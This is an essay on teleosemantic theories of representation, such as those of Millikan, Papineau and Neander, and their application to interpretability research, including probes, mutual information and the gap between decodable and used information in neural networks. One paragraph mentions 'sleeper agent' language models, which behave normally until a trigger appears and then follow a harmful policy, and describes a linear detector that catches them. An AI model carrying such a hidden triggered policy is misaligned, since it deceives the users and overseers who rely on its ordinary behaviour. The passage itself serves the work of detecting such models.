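# What a signal means to its user, and how to test whether a neural network uses the information it contains

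## What is the difference between information that can be read out and information that is used?

An observer can sometimes read information out of a system's internal state that the system does not use. This distinction matters to philosophers who ask what makes a state of a brain or a machine stand for something in the world. It also matters in interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks work inside. Researchers can often predict a fact about a network's input, such as whether a sentence has a plural subject, from the numbers the network computes as it processes that input. They need to do further work to find out whether the network relies on that fact to produce its output.

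Both fields build on a weak notion of information, according to which one thing carries information about another if the two correlate.

### Correlation and mutual information

Two things correlate when the state of one helps to predict the state of the other. Smoke above a forest correlates with fire below, so a person who sees the smoke can guess at the fire. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, turned this idea into a quantity. His starting point was entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a variable Z takes each value z with probability p(z), its entropy is

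H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0, because nobody needs to toss it to know the result. The mutual information between Z and a second variable h is the amount by which learning h reduces the uncertainty about Z:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

Here H(Z|h) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about Z that remains on average for someone who knows h.

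Suppose a forester knows that a tree is either 80 or 120 years old and considers both ages equally likely, so the forester's uncertainty is 1 bit. If counting the tree's rings always gives the right age, no uncertainty remains, and the rings carry the full bit. If the count gives the wrong age one time in ten, whichever age is the true one, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the rings carry about 0.53 bits.

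No process in the tree depends on the number of its rings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2007) gives this example to show that the tree does not use the information in its rings to control its growth or flowering. Only the person who counts the rings uses that information. Describing the rings in Shannon's terms gives a biologist a good tool for inferring the tree's past, but it explains nothing about how the tree works.

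The same gap exists in neuroscience. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) describe a neuron that fires vigorously whenever an animal sees a certain object. An experimenter can tell from the neuron's firing rate when the object is present. But if the firing rate never influences any other process in the brain, it cannot be part of the brain's own code for the object. They illustrate the point with a thermostat in which a wire runs from a temperature gauge to a heater. In one design, the heater stays on as long as current flows. In another, each pulse of current toggles the heater on or off. An engineer who measured only the current could not tell what it did to the heater.

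de-Wit and colleagues conclude that a signal which no receiver decodes should not count as information at all. That is partly a choice of words. Shannon's formula needs only the probabilities with which the values of Z and h occur together, and no receiver appears in it. It is less confusing to let "information" mean correlation and to treat use as a separate property, which some information has and some lacks.

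### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind want to know what a state is about, and correlation alone is not enough to establish that. They distinguish the vehicle, which is a physical or computational state, from the content it carries, which is what that state stands for. The ink on a sign that reads "open" is a vehicle, and its content is that the shop is open. If the owner goes home and forgets to turn the sign round, the ink stays the same even though the shop is closed. In a brain, the vehicle might be the activity of a group of neurons. One vehicle can carry several contents at once, so identifying the vehicle does not identify the content.

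Mutual information is a poor stand-in for content for two reasons. First, it is symmetric, so a tree's age carries exactly as much information about its ring count as the ring count carries about the age. Content is not symmetric, since a portrait represents its sitter but the sitter does not represent the portrait. Second, and more seriously, mutual information does not capture what it means for a signal to be wrong. The forgotten sign is wrong about the shop, but a tree that lost some rings to a severe drought is not wrong about its age. A forester who counts the rings may be.

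Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, shows why correlation or causation alone cannot easily explain how a mental state can be in error. He considers a deliberately crude theory, which nobody holds, that a state means whatever causes it. A red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red lamp can cause the same visual state, so on this theory the state means "a red wall, or a white wall in red light". That is true in both cases, so an observer who takes the white wall for a red one has made no mistake. A theory that a state means whatever it correlates with best has the same problem, because the state correlates more tightly with this disjunction than with redness. Something else must make "red wall" the content instead of the disjunction, and philosophers disagree about what.

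Error also matters for explanation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines that the language model BERT is used to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and that it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion may be false, but it makes sense only if some state inside the model can mean "verb" when the word is a noun. On an account that equates a state's content with whatever produced the state, the researcher could not state the hypothesis.

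### Activations, the downstream system and probes

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and computes a new one. The vector a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer updates one vector per token, and after the last layer the model converts a vector into a probability for every possible next token.

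To study one layer, a researcher can divide the network into two parts at that layer. Harding calls the first part the upstream system, which turns an input s into an activation h(s). The second part is the downstream system, which computes the output from h(s). The researcher can choose any layer, so what counts as downstream depends on that choice. In the simplest case, the input affects the output only through h(s).

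Harding also points out that a single activation, taken alone, has no mutual information with anything, because a quantity that never varies cannot reduce uncertainty. Mutual information is a property of the whole pattern of activations over many inputs. Harding therefore treats the pattern as the primary vehicle, and says that one activation bears information only relative to some way of decoding it.

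A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to decode a property from a network's activations. To build a probe for plural subjects, they run the network on a few thousand sentences whose subjects they have already labelled singular or plural, and store the activation for each sentence. They train the probe on some of these activations and test it on the rest, without changing the network's own weights. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a prediction.

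A probe's test score gives a bound on mutual information. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. In expectation this loss, L, cannot fall below H(Z|h), since no decoder can remove uncertainty that the activation leaves open. It follows that

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L

If half the sentences have plural subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. This is only a lower bound, so a poor score may mean that the information is absent or that the probe was too simple to extract it. Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. As *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) notes, the relation between activation and property can be arbitrarily complicated without changing H(Z|h). A property is therefore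 decodable only relative to a stated kind of probe.

None of this refers to the downstream system. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, traces the omission to the procedure itself. Engineers train the network on its own task. Later, researchers train the probe on the stored activations, and by then the original task has dropped out of the picture. The probe's accuracy shows that activation and property correlate, and leaves open whether the property plays any part in the network's predictions. (Probes can also mislead about the correlation itself, a separate problem with its own literature.)

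### A network with two hidden units

A network small enough to work out by hand shows the difference exactly. Its activation is a pair of numbers, (a, b), where a is +1 if the input has property A and −1 if it does not, and b represents property B in the same way. The downstream system answers "yes" with probability σ(4a), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

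| Activation (a, b) | Probe for A | Probe for B | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | present | present | 0.98 |
| (+1, −1) | present | absent | 0.98 |
| (−1, +1) | absent | present | 0.02 |
| (−1, −1) | absent | absent | 0.02 |

A linear probe that looks only at the second number recovers B without error. If B holds for half the inputs, the activations carry 1 bit about B, the most they could carry. If we flip the sign of b on any input, keep a fixed and let the downstream system finish the computation, the output does not change. If we flip a instead, the probability of "yes" goes from 0.98 to 0.02, or from 0.02 to 0.98. A network *uses* a piece of information when changing that information, and nothing else, changes how the network performs its task. By this standard the toy network uses A but not B, although both can be decoded perfectly.

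Now suppose we replace the downstream system with one that computes σ(4b). The activations and probe scores stay the same, but the network now uses B and ignores A. A probe depends only on activations and labels, which are identical in the two networks, so no probe could tell them apart.

Watching inputs and outputs can also mislead. Suppose each property holds for half the inputs, and A and B agree on nine inputs out of ten. In the original network, the average probability of "yes" is then about 0.89 when B is present and 0.11 when it is absent. An observer could easily conclude that the network responds to B, but flipping b alone shows that it does not. This is why the definition of use requires that nothing else be changed.

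Whether a property is decodable also depends on the probe, as the toy network shows. Let C be the property that A and B are both present or both absent. The activation determines C, but no linear probe can recover it, because no straight line in the (a, b) plane separates (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) from the other two points. A probe with an extra layer can recover it. The downstream system σ(4a) does not use C, whether or not a probe can decode it.

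One possible reason that a network computes information it doesn't use is that the information is left over from earlier processing (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Something close to the toy case occurs in trained networks. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used probes to decode how deeply brackets were nested from small networks. Removing the directions that the probes had found hardly reduced the networks' accuracy, though other interventions suggested that those directions help to steer the networks' attention.

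Decodable information is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then to follow a harmful policy. A simple linear detector applied to the activations scored a random triggered prompt above a random ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. Such a detector works as long as the correlation holds on new prompts, whether or not the model uses the direction that the detector reads. But explaining the harmful behaviour, or stopping it by editing the activations, requires knowing what the model uses.

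In the toy network, one can test whether the system relies on what a probe finds by flipping a number and checking whether the output changes. This test is harder to apply to trained networks, because they rarely keep one property in one number, and a change aimed at one property may disturb others. Engineers can list every multiplication that such a network performs, but the list does not show which ones relate to plural subjects.

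Even a perfect test of this kind might not show what makes a state mean one thing and not another. Martínez calls this the content question. Suppose A is "the subject is plural", and in the network's training sentences all plural subjects, and no others, end in "s". Flipping a still changes the output, but it doesn't show whether a means "plural" or "ends in s". Whether the network has made a mistake on the word "children" depends on which of these a means. Consumer-based theories explain a state's meaning in terms of the mechanism that responds to it.

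## How can the user of a signal fix what the signal means?

On the crude causal theory, a state means whatever causes it, so it can never be wrong. If a white wall under a red lamp fools someone, the wall becomes part of what the state means. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name that goes back to Jerry Fodor, because the theory adds an "or" that does not belong in the state's content. The problem also arises when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose Mick's stories about his childhood dog remind Scott of his childhood cat. Talk about a dog has then caused a thought about a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that, on the crude theory, Scott's thoughts about cats are therefore partly about talk of dogs.

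One repair is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, such as ordinary daylight, which would exclude the white wall under the red lamp. But the theorist has to say which conditions are good without referring to what the state means. Defining them as "conditions in which the state is true" would be circular, because whether the state is true depends on what it means, and that is what the theory has to explain.

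Consumer-based theories avoid this difficulty because they do not sort causes into good and bad. Their defenders look at a state's effects and ask which condition in the world makes those effects successful.

### Functions that a mechanism can fail to perform

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each published a theory of this kind in 1984. Both theories belong to teleosemantics, a family of views that derive a state's content from biological functions. Most teleosemanticists define a mechanism's proper function as the effect for which selection preserved earlier mechanisms of the same type. For example, hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because the pumping, not the noise, kept their ancestors alive, so the function of a heart is to pump blood.

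A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because ancestral hearts pumped. Defenders of teleosemantics use this distinction between what a mechanism does and what its function is to explain how a state can be false. A mechanism can have a function that it rarely performs successfully. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, as Papineau (2016) observes in *Teleosemantics*, but fertilisation is still their function because the rare successes explain why males produce them.

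Most versions of the theory allow learning or cultural transmission, as well as natural selection, to establish a function. A being with no history of any kind, such as the philosophers' imaginary "Swampman", remains a difficulty for the theory.

### Millikan's account, step by step

When a beaver detects danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive for cover. Millikan's account of what the splash means has four steps.

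1. Identify the producer and the consumer. The beaver that splashes is the producer, and the beavers that dive are the consumers. Evolution has adapted the two to each other. Millikan does not require a consumer to be a thinking system, and critics have charged that this makes consumers too easy to find.
2. Find the consumer's proper function. Diving in response to a splash has the function of getting beavers out of danger.
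3. Explain the past successes. On some occasions, diving after a splash helped ancestral beavers to survive, and so helped to preserve the habit. On those occasions there was danger nearby. When there was none, a beaver that dived merely lost some time. Millikan calls danger a "Normal" condition for the success of diving. The capital letter marks a technical sense: a Normal condition is one that helps to explain the successes, however often or seldom it holds.
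4. Take that condition as the content. The splash means that there is danger here, now.

If a beaver slaps its tail because a harmless branch fell into the water, the splash is false. Diving serves its function only if there is danger, and there was none. The branch caused the splash but is not part of what the splash means.

Beavers also needed oxygen and gravity on each of those occasions, but the splash does not mean "danger, in the presence of oxygen". Millikan excludes such background conditions because they do not vary with the signal. The time and place of a splash correspond to the time and place of danger, but no similar rule pairs some splashes with oxygen and others with its absence. In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, Bergman (2021) states the general requirement that each member of a family of signals must have its own condition.

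The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark things that move past its eyes. Its visual system produces a state that varies with the object's position, and its tongue-snapping mechanism consumes that state. Millikan first took the state to mean there was an edible bug at that position. Later she preferred "frog food", since snapping helped ancestral frogs only when it fed them.

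### How Papineau's version differs

Papineau states his theory as a schema. If a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve an end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B will bring about E.

His example is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into the trees, those that hear the eagle call look up, and those that hear the snake call look down. Looking up helps a monkey survive if an eagle is nearby, so the eagle call means "eagle", even if clouds and low-flying aeroplanes set off most eagle calls.

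Millikan would agree about the monkeys, but she and Papineau differ over which success matters. Millikan asks how the consumer contributed to its own preservation by selection, and for a frog the answer is getting fed. Papineau considers only the consumer's *specific function*, the most immediate effect that it has the job of producing. A heart's specific function is to pump blood. Pumping also helps supply the body with oxygen, but if the lungs fail, the heart has still done its job. Similarly, a frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught an insect, whether or not the insect nourishes the frog. Papineau therefore takes the frog's state to mean that there is a flying insect in a certain direction.

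In his early work, he also holds that a desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for producing, and that a belief's content depends on the desires it serves. Suppose that a desire for food and a certain belief together lead someone to go to the fridge. The belief means that there is food in the fridge, because going there will satisfy the desire only if there is.

New desires are hard for this view to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a desire to dance round a magnolia tree on a starry night while wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has ever had this desire, so selection cannot have favoured it for anything. Papineau can reply that a new desire gets its content from familiar concepts, such as "tree" and "carrot", which acquired their content as parts of older beliefs and desires. He then has to explain why the desire to dance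 round the tree gets its content from its parts when the belief about the fridge does not.

### A signal whose strongest correlate is not its content

The same structure of sender and receiver appears outside biology in what are now called signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. In the simplest of these games, the world is in one of two states. The sender sees which state it is and sends one of two signals. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Each act suits a different state, and both players gain if the act suits the actual state. They always gain if the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver responds accordingly. They would do equally well if both swapped the two signals, so the signals get their meaning only from how the players use them. Brian Skyrms later developed the theory of such games. Papineau notes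 that in this tradition, too, a signal is true when the receiver's response to it serves the receiver's ends. However, Lewis and Skyrms take those ends for granted rather than deriving them from biological functions.

A game with an unreliable sender shows how the consumer's success can settle the content when correlation points elsewhere. Suppose that some small animals give an alarm, and that those who hear it flee. When the alarm sounds, there is a shadow on the ground 95% of the time and a predator overhead 90% of the time. Both are rare when there is no alarm. Fleeing from a predator is worth 20 units, on whatever scale measures survival and reproduction, and fleeing from anything else costs 1 unit in lost feeding time. A hundred alarms might divide up like this:

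| What is present | Alarms out of 100 | If the alarm means "shadow" | If the alarm means "predator" | Gain from fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow and predator | 88 | true | true | +20 |
| Shadow only (a passing cloud) | 7 | true | false | −1 |
| Predator only (a dull day) | 2 | false | true | +20 |
| Neither | 3 | false | false | −1 |

If a signal meant whatever it correlates with most strongly, the alarm would mean "shadow". On the consumer account it means "predator", because the predator's presence explains why fleeing succeeds. Animals that flee a shadow when there is no predator waste their effort, but they gain the full benefit from fleeing a predator even if there is no shadow. Once we know whether a predator is present, knowing about the shadow doesn't help us predict the gain. The seven alarms at passing clouds are therefore mistakes.

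The result does not depend on the alarm's being accurate. If a predator is present at a proportion p of alarms, the average gain from fleeing is

20p − (1 − p)

and this is positive whenever p is greater than 1/21, or just under 5%. An alarm that was false nine times in ten would still bring an average gain of 1.1 units, so selection could preserve it, and it would still mean "predator". Papineau makes the same point about vervets. He supposes, without claiming that it is so, that clouds and aeroplanes cause the vast majority of eagle calls. The false calls bring no benefit. The true ones do, and they are the reason that the monkeys have the call.

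A different response would change what the alarm means. Imagine a second species whose alarm has exactly the same correlations, but whose listeners respond only by widening their pupils, which helps them only in shadow. For this species, the alarm means "shadow". An observer who recorded every alarm and everything that accompanied it, but never looked at the listeners, could not tell the two species apart.

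In Lewis's game, both sides gain from successful communication, and standard teleosemantics has a similar requirement. Some cases in nature do not meet it. For example, female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* includes this flash among several signals that are not true on Millikan's account. Whether it is a false signal or no signal at all is disputed, because the two kinds of firefly have no history of cooperation. Some biologists and philosophers hold that signalling can evolve without any common interest. Artiga's *Signaling without Cooperation* defends the standard view against them.

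### The magnetic bacteria and the producer's side

Fred Dretske, another founder of this field, approached content from the producer's side, starting with a strict notion of indication. A state R indicates a condition C if, given R and suitable background conditions, the probability of C is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, as long as only people ring doorbells. If doorbells were made out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them, the ringing would no longer indicate that a person is there.

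A state can indicate only what is true, so indication leaves no room for error. To allow for error, Dretske held that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A state can acquire this function through learning. In Stich's summary, conditioning can link an inner state to a movement because the state indicates some feature of the world, and indicating that feature then becomes the state's function. The consumer's behaviour is part of this account, but a state must already indicate something to acquire the function.

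Dretske illustrated a problem with his proposal using some ocean bacteria that cannot live with oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line up with the earth's magnetic field and so direct the bacteria down to the oxygen-free sediment on the ocean floor. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may follow it upwards and die. Whether the magnetosomes are then in error depends on their function. They indicate the direction of oxygen-free sediment only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, and selection favoured them for both. If their function is to indicate the local field, they do so correctly even near the bar magnet. Dretske concluded that the bacteria do not offer a clear case of error.

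Millikan's theory offers a way out. The consumer here is the mechanism that moves the bacterium along the line of its magnets. Moving along that line helped ancestral bacteria only when it led to oxygen-free surroundings. The alignment of the magnets therefore means "no oxygen that way", and the bar magnet makes it false. Papineau's schema gives the same answer if reaching oxygen-free surroundings is the end of the steering system. (Real bacteria do not all fit the example. WHOI's *Magnetic Misfits*, from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, concerns south-seeking bacteria in the northern hemisphere, whose behaviour existing models do not explain.)

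Dretske's own solution was to require learning. If an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant object, no fixed list of nearby stimuli, such as magnetic fields or patterns of light, covers every way the object could trigger the animal's internal state. The state's function must therefore concern the object itself. Barry Loewer objected that every animal stops learning when it dies, so the list for any actual animal is finite. The requirement would also mean that innate senses could not misrepresent. Dretske later dropped learning as a condition for having content at all.

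Karen Neander developed a different producer-based theory. She argued that sensory systems have *response functions*: selection can favour a system for going into a particular state because of a certain feature, and the state then represents that feature. A frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving, and this response benefited ancestral frogs. On Neander's theory, the frog's state therefore means "small, dark, moving thing". It does not represent nutritional value, because nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eye, so selection cannot have favoured frogs for responding to it.

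This theory also allows for error. A frog with damage to a brain region called the thalamus may snap at an experimenter's hand or at its own limbs, and then its visual state is false. But a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has made no perceptual mistake. Neander counts this in her theory's favour, because the frog is working just as it evolved to work and she finds it strange to say that its visual system has made an error. Papineau answers that a healthy mechanism can fail to perform its function because its surroundings are unhelpful. This is plausible for sperm, since one that never meets an egg need not be defective.

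A producer-based theorist has to explain why the frog does not represent something nearer still, such as the light striking its retina, since its visual system responds to that too. Neander answers that selection favoured the response to the light only as a means of responding to the object. Bergman reports that many philosophers think this answer fails. Millikan's side faces a version of the same difficulty. Light does not feed a frog, but ancestral frogs could not have found their food without it, so the light may be one of the conditions that explain their success.

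Scientific practice does not clearly favour either side. Neander and Peter Schulte argue that theories of vision must start with states that represent visible surface features, because the visual system works out everything else from those. On their view, "frog food" is the wrong kind of content for a science of frog vision. Withrington reads the frog and toad studies they cite differently. He says the biologists wrote of animals recognising *prey* by means of the small moving stimulus. If he is right, the biologists' usage does not match "small, dark, moving thing". It does not match "frog food" either, since he knows of no biologist who claims that a frog recognises nutritional value as such.

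### Fly, food or harmless food?

The choice between these contents affects which snaps are mistakes. Suppose a frog snaps at a pellet, a bit of dark meat dangling from a thread, a fly that carries a disease, and a healthy fly.

| What the frog's state might mean | Pellet | Dangled meat | Infected fly | Healthy fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small, dark, moving thing | true | true | true | true |
| flying insect | false | false | true | true |
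| food | false | true | true | true |
| harmless food | false | true | false | true |

Fodor argued that we cannot decide between such candidates by appealing to selection. Suppose that in the frog's natural habitat, all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Then snapping at flies brings the same benefits as snapping at small, dark, moving things. A biologist could describe the frog's function either way, and if content depends on which description we choose, the theory has not explained content.

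Defenders reply that two features can always occur together and still differ in what they cause. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, a fly feeds a frog because of what it is made of, not because it is dark.

Neander accepted this reply but showed that it does not settle the frog's case. Selection often favours a trait for a chain of effects. She imagines an antelope with a gene that changes the shape of its haemoglobin. The new shape increases its uptake of oxygen, so the antelope can climb to higher ground, where it finds richer pasture, becomes healthier and has more offspring. Every link in this chain helps to explain why the gene spread. Likewise, the frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, which enables the frog to catch flies and so get food. None of these is a side effect like the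 thumping of the heart, so there are several correct answers to the question of what selection favoured the visual system for.

Bergman, following an observation by Martínez, describes the choice as a trade-off. Contents near the end of the chain make the state true less often than contents near the start, but they make a true state worth more to the animal. For example, if the imaginary alarm means "shadow", it is true 95% of the time, and fleeing from a true alarm brings an average gain of about 18.5 units. If it means "predator", it is true 90% of the time, and the average gain is 20.

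The argument that the alarm means "predator" also supports a more specific meaning, which is a problem for consumer theorists. Suppose that 30 of the 90 predators have just eaten and would not attack. Fleeing from them achieves nothing, so past successes depended on the other 60, and by the same reasoning the alarm should mean "hungry predator". Withrington argues that the leopard call of real vervets would likewise have to mean something like "carnivore that is hungry or has cubs to feed". Neander made the same objection with male hoverflies, which chase females in the air. Chasing a female contributes to the next generation only if she is fertile and survives to lay her eggs. If the male's state means "a fertile female that no bat will eat soon", then he misrepresents whenever he chases an infertile one.

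Millikan replied that a state can represent only what its producer can detect, and that a male hoverfly has no natural signs of fertility to go by. This would remove the unwanted detail, but it brings the producer back into the account. It also may not work, because by "detect" Millikan means only a kind of correlation, and the male's state does correlate with fertile females, since he is more likely to be in that state when one is near. Martínez has shown how to calculate such correlations. A stricter notion of detection, on which fertility would have to cause the state, might work, but it would bring Millikan's theory much closer to Neander's.

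Papineau relies on specific functions instead. The frog's chain of effects runs through several organs, and catching is the only link that belongs to the prey-catching system. If the frog catches a fly but fails to swallow it, some other system is at fault. This gives him a principled reason to say that the signal's content is "flying insect" and not "stomach filler" or "source of nutrients". He had earlier held that the frog's content was indeterminate, but this argument changed his mind. Bergman objects, asking why the specific function is to catch flying insects and not to catch non-poisonous flying insects, when the frog has no other system for avoiding poison. The objection seems good, because Papineau's argument rules out effects that depend on other organs but does not by itself rule out facts about the insect that no organ checks.

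Withrington's own proposal combines the two approaches. What a signal represents must help make the consumer's response worthwhile and must also help cause the producer to send the signal. For the imaginary alarm, this rules out "shadow", because a shadow alone does not make fleeing worthwhile, and "hungry predator", because hunger does not set off the alarm. "Predator" meets both conditions. The drawback is that the consumer alone no longer fixes the content.

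Bergman would rather accept that the frog's state has no single content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* defines indeterminacy as a problem for a theory only when science and common sense warrant a single content. Bergman doubts that they do for the frog, because philosophers still disagree, after decades of debate, about which content a good theory should assign. Some contents are still ruled out, such as "airgun pellet", because ancestral frogs gained nothing from snapping at airgun pellets.

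A theorist who accepts this indeterminacy has to explain how error is still possible, since functions were brought in to make room for error. When a healthy frog snaps at a pellet, its state is true on one candidate content and false on the others, and there may be no fact about whether the frog is mistaken. When a brain-damaged frog snaps at its own leg, its state is false on every candidate. The theory therefore still allows clear errors, but fewer than one might have hoped. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, judges such a theory by whether it still accounts for what we expect of content: that a state can be wrong, that it makes sense of the behaviour it leads to, and that it carries information about what it represents. He argues that indeterminate versions of teleosemantics can meet this test. He does not think that human beliefs must be as indeterminate as the frog's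 state, because the inferential connections between beliefs also narrow down what each can mean.

### Creatures that avoid predators without recognising them

Paul Pietroski objected to the consumer account in 1992 with a case where it gives a fairly definite answer that many people find wrong. He imagines simple, colour-blind creatures called kimus, which predators called snorfs hunt in a valley at dawn. A mutation gives one kimu a mechanism that enters a state B whenever something red is in view, and the kimu likes the experience. Every morning it climbs the nearest hill towards the red of the sunrise. Snorfs do not hunt on hills, so this kimu and its descendants survive, and the mutation spreads.

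Approaching red things helped the kimus only because it took them away from the snorfs. On the consumer account, B therefore means something like "no snorfs that way", although "red" seems the more natural reading. Pietroski points out that nothing in the kimus' behaviour supports the "no snorfs" reading. A kimu might never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one if it did. If someone planted a red flag in the middle of a crowd of snorfs, the kimus would hurry towards it.

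Millikan accepts the conclusion. She distinguishes the property that a state represents from the property that causes it. She argues that a tortoise heading for its dinner represents food, even though being nutritious is invisible and cannot affect its eyes. Her reply shows that a state can represent something that does not directly cause it, but it gives weaker support to the claim that B is such a state. She and Neander disagree about the tortoise, and on Neander's theory B means "red", because the kimus' mechanism evolved to respond to red.

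Carolyn Price defends the same conclusion by arguing that it better explains what the kimus do, since avoiding snorfs is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at the sunrise. But people do climb hills to look at sunrises. Her interpretation also makes the red flag harder to explain, because a creature that wanted to avoid snorfs would have to be unable to notice that it was walking into a crowd of them.

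Papineau replies that the objection gets much of its force from details that Pietroski's original story does not contain. We picture the kimus as having a general sense of colour, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. Many different responses would then depend on state B. Snorfs have nothing to do with success in picking an apple, so the condition for success that all these responses share might well be that something is red. In that case, the consumer account would also give "red" as B's meaning. If B never does anything except send the kimus uphill at dawn, Papineau finds "snorf-free" a natural enough reading.

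Some real animals, like the kimus, live in places where they meet few predators, and biologists explicitly deny that they do so by recognising predators or their absence. Withrington also describes Spix's disc-winged bat, which roosts inside rolled-up leaves. A bat in a suitable leaf calls, and members of its group fly to the call. The roost protects them from predators, so by the reasoning that gave "snorf-free", the call should mean at least partly "safe from predators here". But the biologists who study these bats take the call to give the location of the roost. Papineau's reply works best for a state that many mechanisms use, because each mechanism puts its own limit on what the state can mean. It does not clearly help with this call if the bats respond only by flying to the leaf.

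## Do the parts of a trained network have consumers and functions in the required sense?

Beavers dive at the sound of a tail slap because diving helped their ancestors survive. A language model contains layers that do arithmetic on the output of earlier layers, and its abilities come from training rather than natural selection. To apply a consumer-based theory to one of its activations, we need to find a consumer of that activation that has a function it can fail to perform. In a network, it may be too easy to find consumers and too hard to find functions for them.

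### Sparks, hormones and bees

If we count layer 12 of a network as the consumer of whatever layer 11 produces, then by the same reasoning every activation before the last layer has a consumer, and the theory would imply that any network, however trivial, has representations throughout. Philosophers call a theory with this fault too liberal.

Millikan's theory does exclude some cases. A contraction of the biceps represents nothing to the bones of the forearm, because the bones do not have the function of behaving differently when the muscle pulls. But the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that the theory still counts too many things as representations. In a flintlock pistol, pulling the trigger drives a flint against steel, and the spark ignites the powder. The flint and steel have the function of making a spark when someone pulls the trigger, and the powder has the function of exploding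 when the spark touches it. The spark therefore has a producer and a consumer, but it would be very odd to say that it represents the trigger pull to the powder.

Millikan could reply that a pistol is not a biological system. Butlin therefore adds an example from Peter Schulte, the hormone vasopressin. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, releases vasopressin, which makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. Butlin assumes for the sake of argument that only one kind of stimulus triggers the release and that nothing else has this effect on the kidneys. Under these assumptions, the process works much like the pistol, yet on Millikan's theory the hormone represents that the blood is too concentrated.

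He objects partly because this sounds strange, but also because, if we already know that the arrangement has a biological function, saying that vasopressin represents a high concentration explains no more than saying that a high concentration causes its release.

Schulte's own remedy is to require that the producer of a representation be able to detect the same distant condition through many different stimuli, as a bird's visual system can detect a predator from many angles. Butlin thinks this excludes too much. Honeybees that smell a certain flower in the hive fly to a place where they have found that flower before. He assumes that only one mixture of chemicals, say the scent of chrysanthemums, produces the relevant state in the bee. The state therefore fails Schulte's test, but the bee combines it with a memory of where the chrysanthemums are, and rewards can change how the bee responds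 to it. The bee can also fly to the same place without smelling anything. The scent state therefore helps to explain why the bee flies there now, which is a separate question from how it flies. In the kidneys the two questions are not separate, because the hormone's action is the way they come to take up more water.

### When is a consumer active?

Butlin concludes that a state can be a representation because it has an *active* consumer, even if its producer is simple. The difficulty is to say what "active" means. He rejects two definitions:

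- *The consumer can respond to the same state in more than one way.* Silk trees fold their leaves at night under the control of a chemical. If the tree could also make a substance that blocked this chemical, the leaves would sometimes stay open when they would otherwise close. They would be no more active than before.
- *Other causes can produce the same response.* A second hormone that acted on the kidneys just as vasopressin does would not turn vasopressin into a representation.

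The definition he prefers, with some reservations, requires two separate mechanisms. One is the smallest mechanism whose function is to behave differently when the state is present, and the other is the smallest mechanism that generates the resulting behaviour. Neither may be part of the other. An ant that smells an alarm chemical and rushes towards its source meets this condition, because one mechanism detects the chemical and the ant's motor system, which also produces its other movements, does the running. In the silk tree, the channels that respond to the chemical are part of the joint that moves the leaf, so the tree does not meet the condition.

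The toy network that answers "yes" with probability σ(4a) does not seem to meet Butlin's condition either. One operation both responds to *a* and generates the answer, so the network uses the information about property A in much the same way as the powder uses the spark. But *a* may still represent something, because Butlin offers his condition as sufficient for representation and leaves open whether it is necessary.

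For a larger network, the answer depends on what we count as the behaviour. If layer 12's behaviour is to compute the next activation, then again a single operation responds to the input and generates the output. But if the behaviour is the word the model prints, one group of components might register that the subject is plural, while a different group produces "are", and also produces it when the subject is "you". That would look more like the ant. Butlin finds the same ambiguity in the human brain, where activity in the orbitofrontal cortex represents how rewarding different outcomes would be. If the effect of this activity is another brain state, such as an estimate of an action's value, his condition may fail. If the effect is a bodily movement, the motor system generates the movement and the condition holds. So a layer isn't an active consumer just because it comes later in the network,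 and researchers would have to examine which components of the particular network respond to the input and which generate the output.

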